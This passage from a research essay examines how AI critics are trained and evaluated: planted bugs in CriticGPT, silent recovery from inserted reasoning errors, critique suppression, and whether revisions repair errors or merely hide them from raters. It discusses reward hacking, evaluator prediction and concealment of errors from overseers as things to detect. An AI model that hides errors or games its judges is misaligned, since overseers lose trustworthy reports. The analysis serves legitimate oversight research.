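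The critic had the same advantage with summaries, where a person checked its critiques, and the discriminator still did better. Taken alone, this suggests that the true gap is larger than the measured one. But summaries have no ground truth, so labelers also decided which of the selected summaries were better. The discriminator had learned to predict labelers' objections and was then scored on labelers' opinions. If labelers tend to overlook unsupported causal claims, ignoring those claims would not lower the discriminator's score.

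A critic could even score worse for finding a real error. If it points out an unsupported causal claim and the person checking the critique agrees, the method rejects that summary. Other labelers, who compare the summaries without seeing the critique, may overlook the error and prefer the rejected summary. The paper warns that all its measures for summaries may be flawed, especially if labelers systematically miss certain errors. The 3-SAT result is more reliable because a program determined which answers were correct.

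Saunders and colleagues point out that the discriminator might also predict an objection without having found an error. It could identify which labeler wrote an answer from the writing style, and predict a critique because that person's answers tend to attract more of them. A critic would then have nothing to describe. They suggest this may make the gap hard to close on realistic tasks, but they did not measure the effect.

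A cue of this kind is information about the person who wrote the answer, not about errors or the person judging the answer, so using it isn't evaluator prediction. But a discriminator could pick up similar cues about raters. If raters check long passages less carefully, it could learn that they seldom object to summaries of long passages. That would help it predict when a rater won't object, but to predict a missed error it would also have to know that the summary contains an error.

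### Corrections that go unmentioned

More recent work studies the gap between detecting errors and describing them in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into this working and let the models continue. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the researchers inserted "3 + 4 = 6", the model subtracted six from 16 and concluded that she earns $20 a day. In its final answer, it then added three and four correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the change.

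On a set of grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the correct final answer without correcting the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and reached the correct answer without correcting it in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers or had ignored their reasoning and solved the problems from scratch. Silent recovery also occurred on new, unpublished problems. When the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning, the largest model's rate of silent recovery fell only from 74% to 67%.

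But the reasoning still contained the numbers three and four, so the model could have added them again without detecting that an earlier line had six. The paper's evidence against this explanation comes from the models' internal states. The researchers averaged these states over final answers that followed an inserted error, did the same for answers that followed correct reasoning, and subtracted one average from the other to get what they call a critique vector. When they added this vector to a model's internal states while the model looked for mistakes in other solutions, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose by about 5% on one benchmark. Subtracting the vector lowered that accuracy.

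Some of this effect could come from the model objecting more often, since adding the vector sometimes made a model reject correct solutions. But a combined score that accounts for both missed errors and wrongly rejected solutions also tended to rise, so the vector seems to affect error detection itself, at least in part.

The finding applies mainly to artificial errors. When the models reasoned without interference, they silently recovered from a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9% of cases, so an error in their own working nearly always led to a wrong final answer. These models would rarely write "3 + 4 = 6" themselves, so it isn't surprising that they can correct it when it is inserted. But a critic most needs to report subtle errors, which the model may not be able to detect at all.

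When Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the inserted error, silent recovery in the largest model fell from 74% to 30%. They attribute the drop to the model correcting the error openly in its written text instead. A model that was hiding the error from a reader would presumably not reveal it so readily.

Other studies use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal states. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that calculated with 30 days in a week and then rated its confidence as 5 out of 5, while a probe gave the reasoning an error score of 0.932. Probes can generalize poorly to other subjects. One trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense science questions, where 0.5 is chance.

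Even when a probe detects an error, the model may be unable to report it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and information that it can use to assess itself. Agolli cites a study in which probes separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while the model's own assessment reached 0.74. The model apparently couldn't use some of the information it contained when it judged its own answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds that successfully reading a model's internal state doesn't mean one can predict its behavior. A critic that fails to mention an error might therefore still contain information about it that it can't report.

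### Flaws noticed in reasoning but missing from the answer

When the model's reasoning mentions the flaw, we know the model could put it into words. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests how AI systems respond to recommendation requests that rest on a faulty premise. In one example, a shopper asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting but doesn't say how much weight it must hold. Other requests contradict the information provided, depend on information the system doesn't have, or ask for something it can't or shouldn't do. The benchmark contains 4,623 such requests, and three AI judges decided whether each response identified the problem.

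Chen and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the final answer for seven models, and they examined 31,172 responses. In 6,625 of these, the model identified the faulty premise in its reasoning but not in its answer. That is 27% of the responses in which the reasoning identified it. They call this share the critique suppression rate, and it ranged from 20% to 31% across models.

The judges' verdicts seem fairly reliable. Two graduate students scored 500 responses by hand and agreed with the judges on detection in 95% of cases. When the faults were removed from 400 of the requests, the models' answers contained false alarms in only 0.55% of cases.

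The suppression rate varied much more between kinds of fault than between models. It was 73% for requests that left out necessary information and 12% for requests that depended on information the system didn't have. A model that detects a missing detail may make a reasonable assumption and answer anyway. If the system has no data on what the user asked about, it is harder to give a useful answer without saying so. The rates could therefore reflect a tendency to answer whenever possible, and not necessarily the concealment that the word "suppression" suggests.

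*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, shows that an omission can have many causes. Its researchers note that a model that leaves something out and a model that can't provide it produce the same output, so they tested 22 models further. Only 4.1% of the failures occurred because a model couldn't distinguish text that met the requirement from text that didn't. When replies lacked practical resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly endorsed the omission. These explanations may not give the real cause, because when the researchers gave a model its own explanation, its new reply met the requirement only 53.2% of the time.

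A critic trained on the library summary could therefore detect the unsupported "because" and still mention only the wrong date. It might rate the causal claim as a minor fault, or have learned from labelers' examples that critiques usually concern facts and dates. It might be asked for one flaw and choose the more obvious one, or detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. None of these explanations requires the critic to have information about what the rater will notice.

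Evaluator prediction would be a better explanation if, among equally serious errors that the critic detects, it were more likely to leave out the ones raters tend to miss. The studies of silent correction and suppressed critiques can't show whether this happens, because they didn't measure what raters would have noticed. The 2022 experiment recorded which planted errors unassisted raters found, but it used those records to measure how much the critic helped, not to test whether the critic could have predicted what raters would find.

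## What changes when critics are rewarded for catching known errors?

A rater who already knows about an error only has to check whether a critique names it. In the business-report example, raters working alone noticed a false citation 20% of the time, so a critique that left it out would usually go unpunished. If a colleague plants the false citation and tells the rater where it is, the critic loses points for the same omission nearly every time, so its reward for catching that error no longer depends on how noticeable the error is.

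Planting a known error doesn't stop the rater's blind spots from affecting the reward for the rest of the critique. The report being critiqued may contain errors that nobody planted, and the rater is as likely to overlook those as before. The rater also has to judge whether the critique's other complaints are real, and knowing about a planted false citation doesn't help with a complaint about the sales forecast.

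Saunders and colleagues planted errors only to measure how much a trained critic helped people. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used planted errors in most of a critic's training data.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first edited the code to insert a subtle bug. In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return the same list several times, so editing one would change them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

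Contractors could also run an existing critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but they report that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the critic twice during the project. As a result, much of the data contains bugs that ChatGPT tended to miss, and much contains bugs that an early CriticGPT tended to miss.

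The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on whether it named the planted bug, missed other serious problems, contained a nitpick or invented a problem, and on how good it was overall. The reward model that scored the critic during training learned to predict only the overall rankings.

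The planted bug therefore affects the reward only through the contractor's overall opinion, which also covers conciseness, style and usefulness. Contractors agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique named the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Those other judgments still depend on what the contractor notices and likes.

### Coverage against invented problems

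A critique that makes more claims is more likely to name the planted bug, and also more likely to include something false. McAleese and colleagues added a search step that lets developers choose how much of one to accept for the other:

1. The critic has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with a further quotation and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques.
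4. The search picks the candidate with the highest value of *r* + λ*n*, where *r* is the reward model's score and *n* is the number of passages quoted.

Raising λ favors longer critiques that find more bugs and invent more problems. At the standard setting, critiques commented on four passages on average.

The search was useful because reinforcement learning alone produced a critic that made fewer false claims but sometimes covered less than ordinary ChatGPT did when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would require a full round of data collection and training at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

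### What the planted errors achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on code with mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone.

The natural errors behind the 63% figure came from answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem, so someone had noticed every one of them. McAleese and colleagues found them easier to catch and less severe than the planted bugs. The figure shows that the critic's skill carries over to mistakes that models make naturally, but it provides little evidence about the natural mistakes that people overlook.

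To test how much the planted bugs mattered, McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural errors, as judged by a GPT-4-based evaluation rather than by people. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about critiques when no known bug anchored their ratings, which gave the reward model poorer data. This is plausible, but unaltered answers also contain fewer serious errors, so the critics had fewer chances to earn reward by finding one. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

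Planting errors also created new blind spots. The version of CriticGPT without search learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Suppose contractors often plant wrong list positions and seldom plant security holes. A critic then gets little reward for looking for security holes, even if the rater would confirm one. The critic can learn this pattern without any information about what raters notice, because it comes from which errors contractors think to plant.

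The hardest test used programming contest problems, where a set of tests determines whether a solution is correct. It was the paper's only test to combine ground truth with natural errors that people struggle to see. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to tell which was which, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get pairs that people found hard to tell apart, while the critic wrote only one critique per solution and couldn't spot the resulting bugs.

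### Answers first rated "flawless"

To find errors that a rater had missed, McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

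The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT flagged a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so the two groups differ in more than the presence of a critique. If the critic has any skill, the answers it flags contain more errors, and an unaided contractor would also have downgraded them more often.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 12% of "flawless" answers have a serious flaw and an unaided contractor notices half of those flaws, which gives the observed 6%. Suppose also that the critic claims a problem in 40% of answers, including all the flawed ones. Then 30% of the answers it picks out are flawed, and an unaided contractor would downgrade 15% of them. The critiques would therefore have raised the rate from 15% to 24%, rather than from 6% to 24%. To measure the effect properly, the researchers would have had to send the same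 answers to other contractors without the critiques.

Some of the downgrades may also be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about problems the critic invented, and this test had no ground truth to check the downgrades against.

Still, selection can't fully explain the result. Even if the critic only picked out the worse answers and its critiques had no effect on contractors, it would still have detected flaws that the first contractor missed. Most of the answers weren't code, so the critic's skill also extended beyond its training material. But the 6% shows that another person would notice at least some of these flaws. The test therefore gives evidence that the critic could detect errors, but no evidence about whether it could predict which flaws the first contractor would miss.

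### Checking the criticisms of proofs

CriticGPT's reward depended on contractors who could invent and describe bugs. DeepSeekMath-V2 used experts' scores of proofs instead of planted bugs. Its verifier's reward multiplies how accurately it matches those scores by a second model's rating of whether the problems it reported were real.

The second check led the verifier to invent fewer errors. On held-out proofs, the second model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier predicted the experts' scores no more accurately than before.

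This check doesn't cover missed errors. When a report finds nothing wrong with a proof, the second model is instructed to accept the report, "even if there are obvious errors". Only the comparison with the experts' score penalizes a miss. If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier gets no reward.

In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the second model reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. If enough analyses with confirmed problems agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as fully correct. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts.

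Repetition, like adding raters, helps only with random misses. If the verifier has only a 10% chance of detecting an error on each attempt, its chance of detecting it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. (DeepSeek used 64 attempts in its most thorough searches for proofs.) But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, it will label the proof correct no matter how many attempts it makes. Training then rewards the next verifier for accepting that proof and the proof-writing model for producing more like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, which suggests that such errors were uncommon in the proofs checked.

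The proof-writing model also had to learn to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to rate them as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, when it wrote 32 proofs of a problem, the one it rated highest scored well above the average. The verifier assigned those scores, so this result shows that the model can predict the verifier's verdict, but it is only indirect evidence that the model can recognize a correct proof.

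Human experts provided more direct evidence. They gave the model's proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Shao and colleagues also report that when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the genuine flaws in its own proof. A model that had only learned how the verifier tends to judge proofs would probably identify those flaws less reliably.

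### Rewards from known answers

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can check the critic's verdict against it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems while commenting on each step and marking it right or wrong.

The researchers first trained the model on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. They included a solution only if GPT-5 had judged its final answer correctly. The resulting critic still accepted nearly every answer. It accepted 98.8% of correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones.

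Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers helped a little. Xu and colleagues then added a critique reward, which the model earned when its verdict on its own final answer was correct. They applied this reward only to the words of the critiques, to keep it from interfering with the solutions.

| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-5's critiques | 98.8% | 11.4% | 1.05 |
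| Adding rewards for correct answers | 95.7% | 21.2% | 0.92 |
| Adding the critique reward as well | 89.8% | 42.6% | 1.08 |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers the model rejected, while the share of correct answers it accepted fell by about six percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in error detection.

The last column, which isn't in the paper, suggests a more modest interpretation. The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, in which a critic has some degree of suspicion about each answer and objects when it passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for correct answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold makes the critic reject more answers of both kinds but doesn't change d′.

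By this measure, the final critic separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the critic that only imitated GPT-5. Most of the change seems to be a lower threshold for reporting errors. However, d′ rises by more than a third on two of the five benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, so detection probably improved on some problems. The comparison is rough because each version judged its own answers and the first version often failed to finish with a usable verdict. A lower threshold is still valuable, since a critic that almost never objects is of little use. But a reward for correct verdicts can make a critic report more of the errors it could already partly detect without teaching it to recognize new ones.

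The known answer determines this reward, so it does not depend on what an evaluator notices. An evaluator's attention does matter at two other points. GPT-5 wrote the first critiques, and nobody checked its comments on individual steps against ground truth. The reward also covers only the verdict on the final answer, so a critic can approve a faulty step without losing reward if its final verdict is right. Xu and colleagues report one failure in which the critic approved a line that converted 3 megaparsecs, a unit of distance in astronomy, to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

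Measuring accuracy on individual steps required a judge, GPT-5-mini. On one benchmark, it labeled 19.2% of steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only 10.1% wrong. The critic's measured accuracy on faulty steps was 61.3% with GPT-5-mini as judge and 64.4% with Claude Opus 4.7, so the choice of judge affected this result less than the difference in their labeling rates suggests.

### Judging a critique by the revision it produces

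Developers can also reward the critic when the revised answer is better, whatever the critique claims. This removes the influence of raters who like confident or well-organized critiques, but Xi and colleagues found that it left critics poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When a critic is rewarded based on whether the revised answer is correct, its reward depends on how well the revising model fixes errors and how readily it ignores objections, as well as on the critic's own accuracy. If the critic wrongly objects to a correct answer and the revising model ignores the objection, the answer stays correct and the critic earns full reward for a false alarm. If the critic correctly identifies an error that the revising model can't fix, the critic earns nothing.

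Different rewards also made critics err in opposite directions. When Xi and colleagues rewarded correct revisions, the critics became too conservative and tended to leave wrong answers alone. When they gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critics became too aggressive, which led to more right answers being changed to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

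To solve this, they rewarded correct verdicts first and added the reward for good revisions only in a second stage, while keeping part of the first reward. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by about 9% on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 5.7% on others. Later work supports this order. *RefCritic* (2025) found that training on correct verdicts first was an efficient way to improve a critic before rewarding revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trained critics of AI-built websites, found that mixing the two rewards from the start worked less well than introducing them in stages.

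Code can be judged by running it. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties its critic's reward to test results and reports no reward hacking. Remaining errors fell most for faulty imports, crashes, and mistakes with types and numbers, which the critic also flagged most reliably. But a bug that no test triggers counts as absent, just as an error in a citation does when a human rater doesn't check it.

Most writing tasks have neither tests nor known answers, so a judge has to compare the answers before and after revision. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define a critique's utility as the share of its revised answers that a judge prefers to the original, counting a tie as half. They sampled four critiques of each answer and five revisions for each critique. The judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compared every revision with the original in both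 orders, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first.

In a test with human evaluators, how much people preferred a critique did not reliably match how much it improved the revision. Against a critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques, the new critic led by 8.5 percentage points when people compared the critiques and by 20.5 when they compared the revisions. Against a much larger model with no such training, it led by 50.5 points on critiques but only 19.5 on revisions. Critics trained on direct preferences tended to write thorough analyses with vague advice. Yu and colleagues therefore have a good case for rewarding the revision instead of the critique.

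This design removes one way the evaluator's taste and attention can affect the reward, but leaves another. If the judge doesn't look up sources, a critique that exposes a false citation may earn no more than one that suggests a smoother opening paragraph. A critique that recommends deleting the subtotals from a business report could even score well if the judge finds the shorter report clearer.

There is some evidence that the rewarded revisions fixed real errors. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy after revision rose from 58.1% with one untrained critic to 71.0% after that critic was trained. The choice of judge made little difference, except that the least accurate judge tested produced clearly worse critics. But the judges may all share blind spots, which comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal.

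### Learning from a weaker critic

A critic can be less capable than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answers and let the larger model revise them. The critic might only suggest checking a boundary case or looking for a missing condition, without knowing the answer.

They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness. They then showed the critique to the strong model and trained a copy of it, which couldn't see the critique, to match the original's word-by-word predictions. The aim is for the strong model to answer as if it had already received a good critique.

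Average accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On difficult science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training, so this gain is less secure.

Before training anything, Jin and colleagues tested whether critique quality mattered. The strong model made 16 attempts at each problem, and they counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They compared answers revised with three kinds of critique: those that had helped on another attempt, those picked at random, and those that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, the success rate was 83.8% without revision. The helpful critiques raised it to 92.4%, while the misleading ones lowered it slightly to 83.3%.

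On the instruction test, even the misleading critiques raised the success rate from 77.8% to 88.0%, and the helpful ones raised it only three points more. Most of that gain must have come from the second try. A correct revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique found the error, which is presumably why the researchers added the check for usefulness.

Missed errors have a milder effect here than in ordinary training on critiques. If the weak critic overlooks an error and the answer stays wrong, the filter discards the example. The model doesn't learn to treat the wrong answer as sound, but it also learns nothing about the error. The remaining examples contain errors that the critic can hint at and the strong model can fix. The filter also needs correct answers, so it can't yet replace the evaluator on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

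### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors are useful for training only if the skill carries over to errors that nobody planted. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a case where it mostly didn't. They inserted wrong lines into worked solutions of multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained three small models to follow each wrong line with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct line.

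The models learned to recognize planted errors. The researchers then gave them partial solutions that ended in a natural error, made by a copy of the same base model that had trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, one model's recognition rate fell from 83% on planted errors to 20% on natural ones. Another model's rate in Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. In the best result, the rate fell from 100% to 78%, but that model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

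For multiplication, more than 95% of natural errors appeared, digit for digit, in a sample of 10,000 planted ones, so the planted errors don't seem to have been the wrong kind. Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's context matters. They planted errors at random places, where the model would often have written the correct line. Natural errors occur where the model tends to go wrong, so the faulty calculation that led to the error may also make it look right.

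McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT caught more natural errors and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. CriticGPT was far larger than the models in the multiplication study, learned by reinforcement instead of imitation, and reviewed finished code instead of interrupting its own work. Any of these differences could explain why the skill transferred in this case. The transfer was still incomplete, given the kinds of error CriticGPT had learned to omit.

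More realistic planted errors might help, and models can now produce bugs that look natural to people. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell model-made bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But looking natural may not be enough, since models in the multiplication study failed to generalize from errors that matched natural ones exactly.

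Another approach is to let errors arise by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add a feature to a program and collected the bugs that the agents introduced unintentionally. Models trained to fix 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. Accidental bugs are more natural than planted ones, but they have to be found before they can be used as known errors. *BugPilot* used the program's existing tests to find them, so the collection leaves out every bug that those tests miss.

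## Does revising in response to critiques remove errors or only satisfy the judge?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared conditional refinement, in which a model rewrites its own summary after reading a critique of it, with direct refinement, in which the model sees only the summary. Critiques helped models revise their summaries, but models seemed to improve even more by writing several revisions without a critique and picking the best.

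For conditional refinement, the model wrote several critiques and used the one it predicted a labeler would find most helpful. For direct refinement, it wrote up to eight revisions and chose the one it predicted a labeler would be least likely to criticize. It kept the original summary if it predicted a labeler would be less likely to criticize the original than the revision.

Revising a summary in response to a critique (conditional refinement) and revising it without one (direct refinement) both improved the larger models' summaries but made little difference for small models. Conditional refinement beat a single direct refinement only when the model had selected the critique from several. It then did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which takes a similar amount of computing. Selecting among eight direct refinements seemed to work better still, although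 the results were noisy.

The model selected revisions by predicting labelers' objections, and labelers then judged which version was better. The model could select, and labelers could prefer, a revision that replaced the unsupported "because" in the library summary with a smoother phrase making the same claim.

### Telling repair from concealment

Revision repairs errors if it reduces their true number, measured against ground truth and including errors the evaluator would miss. It conceals errors if the evaluator flags fewer but the true number doesn't fall. Neither definition depends on what the model knows or intends.

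Suppose 30 of 100 business reports contain an arithmetic slip, and the rater flags 27 of them. After revision, the rater flags only nine.

| | Slips | Noticeability | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 3 |
| After repair | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| After concealment | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 21 |

The rater's flags look the same whether the model fixed its errors or hid them, so someone has to check the sums independently to tell which happened. The model may also do some of both. If 20 slips remain and the rater notices 45% of them, the rater again flags nine. Because hiding an error can earn more reward than an unreliable attempt to fix it, a fall in flags is weak evidence of repair.

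Revision can also repair only the errors that evaluators notice. If 30 of the reports also contain a false citation and the model fixes only the slips, the total number of errors falls, but the 24 false citations that the rater would miss remain. The count therefore has to separate the kinds of error and cover the whole revised text, since a revision can introduce new errors.

### Correcting reasoning without outside help

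When problems have known answers, researchers can count errors directly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. Accuracy fell for every model they tested. After two rounds, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The wrong options in the common-sense questions often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push the model toward one of them.

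Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Because revision stops once an answer is correct, the model can't lose a right answer, and even random guessing would raise the score on multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models' main problem was their inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

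They traced another reported gain from revision to a difference in instructions. In a constrained writing task, the request for feedback had explained the task more fully than the original request. When they put the fuller explanation in the original request, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to correct its own answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they asked it to correct its answers. Fine-tuning it on examples of corrections helped only slightly. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, models trained on planted errors later failed to recognize natural ones.

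Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both the model's first and second answers, but the second was hardly better than the first, because the model learned to give its best answer immediately and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real self-correction.

Their method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages:

1. The model earns reward for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by answering better the first time.
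2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers and α sets the size of the bonus. Fixing a wrong answer earns extra reward, and spoiling a right one costs extra.

After this training, revising raised accuracy from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. Before it, revising had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On programming problems, however, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

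Known answers or program tests determined the reward, so these gains count as repair, apart from any bugs that the tests missed.

### Where self-correction stands now

The broad finding from 2023 no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions and word games, again without outside feedback. Across the models' pooled results, revision helped on every benchmark. It helped most on logic puzzles, where it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. A model can check a proposed puzzle solution one condition at a time, even if finding it was hard. Within a varied set of reasoning tasks, the gains were also larger when answers were easier to check.

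Whether revision helps depends heavily on the model. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covers 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on a reading task and 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao et al., 2026) includes a test of a standard method, in which models revise using their own feedback, with seven model settings on hard competition problems. One GPT-5.4 mini setting improved from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the strongest setting, a DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 88.8% to 83.5%.

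Zou and colleagues did better with more thorough checks. In their method, the model tests its answer against the conditions of the problem, then goes through its reasoning step by step, using mathematical software for exact calculations. It accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks.

Overall changes in accuracy hide the many answers that go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The table shows separately the share of wrong answers that revision fixed and the share of right answers that it spoiled. Several of these rates are calculated from the published counts.

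| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics (Kumar and colleagues) | 52.6% → 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| The same model after SCoRe training | 60.0% → 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school mathematics (Zhang) | 17.4% → 43.0% | 35% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles (Stav and colleagues) | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% |
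| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert multiple-choice questions (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Seven settings with two-way checks, mathematics (Zou and colleagues) | 45.6% → 65.7% | 40% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points on the expert questions after revising, but it changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.1 fixed most of its wrong answers on the logic puzzles and kept nearly all of its right ones.

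Zhang's formula helps explain why strong models often gain little from revision. If A is accuracy before revision, R is the share of wrong answers fixed and H is the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy changes by (1 − A)R − AH. At 88.8% accuracy, R has to be nearly eight times H to keep accuracy from falling. Strong models' errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger one did, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors.

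### Fixing what the feedback mentions

Models are much better at fixing an error once somebody points it out. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five attempts without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. When the researchers told models which requirements they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

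In another test, Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist. The models fixed the problems included in the feedback and largely left the rest. If a critic of the library summary doesn't mention the "because", the revision will probably keep it, even if the reviser has not learned what the critic or rater tends to miss.

The near-perfect scores with feedback don't fully establish that the revisions fixed the errors, because the same model, GPT-4.1, decided which requirements an answer had failed and whether the revision met them. The checklists tie its verdicts to specific points, which leaves less room for taste than an overall rating would. But a revision could still pass if it mentioned a required legal rule in words that GPT-4.1 accepts and then applied the rule wrongly.

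*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) removed this uncertainty by using requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a forbidden word. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation, so a model could not hide any. With up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, although the weakest of the 19 models did so in only 17.4%. The best current models can therefore almost always carry out a simple, correct instruction to revise. Their revisions are likely to fail mainly when the feedback is wrong or incomplete, or when the repair requires difficult reasoning.

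### When the author is also the judge

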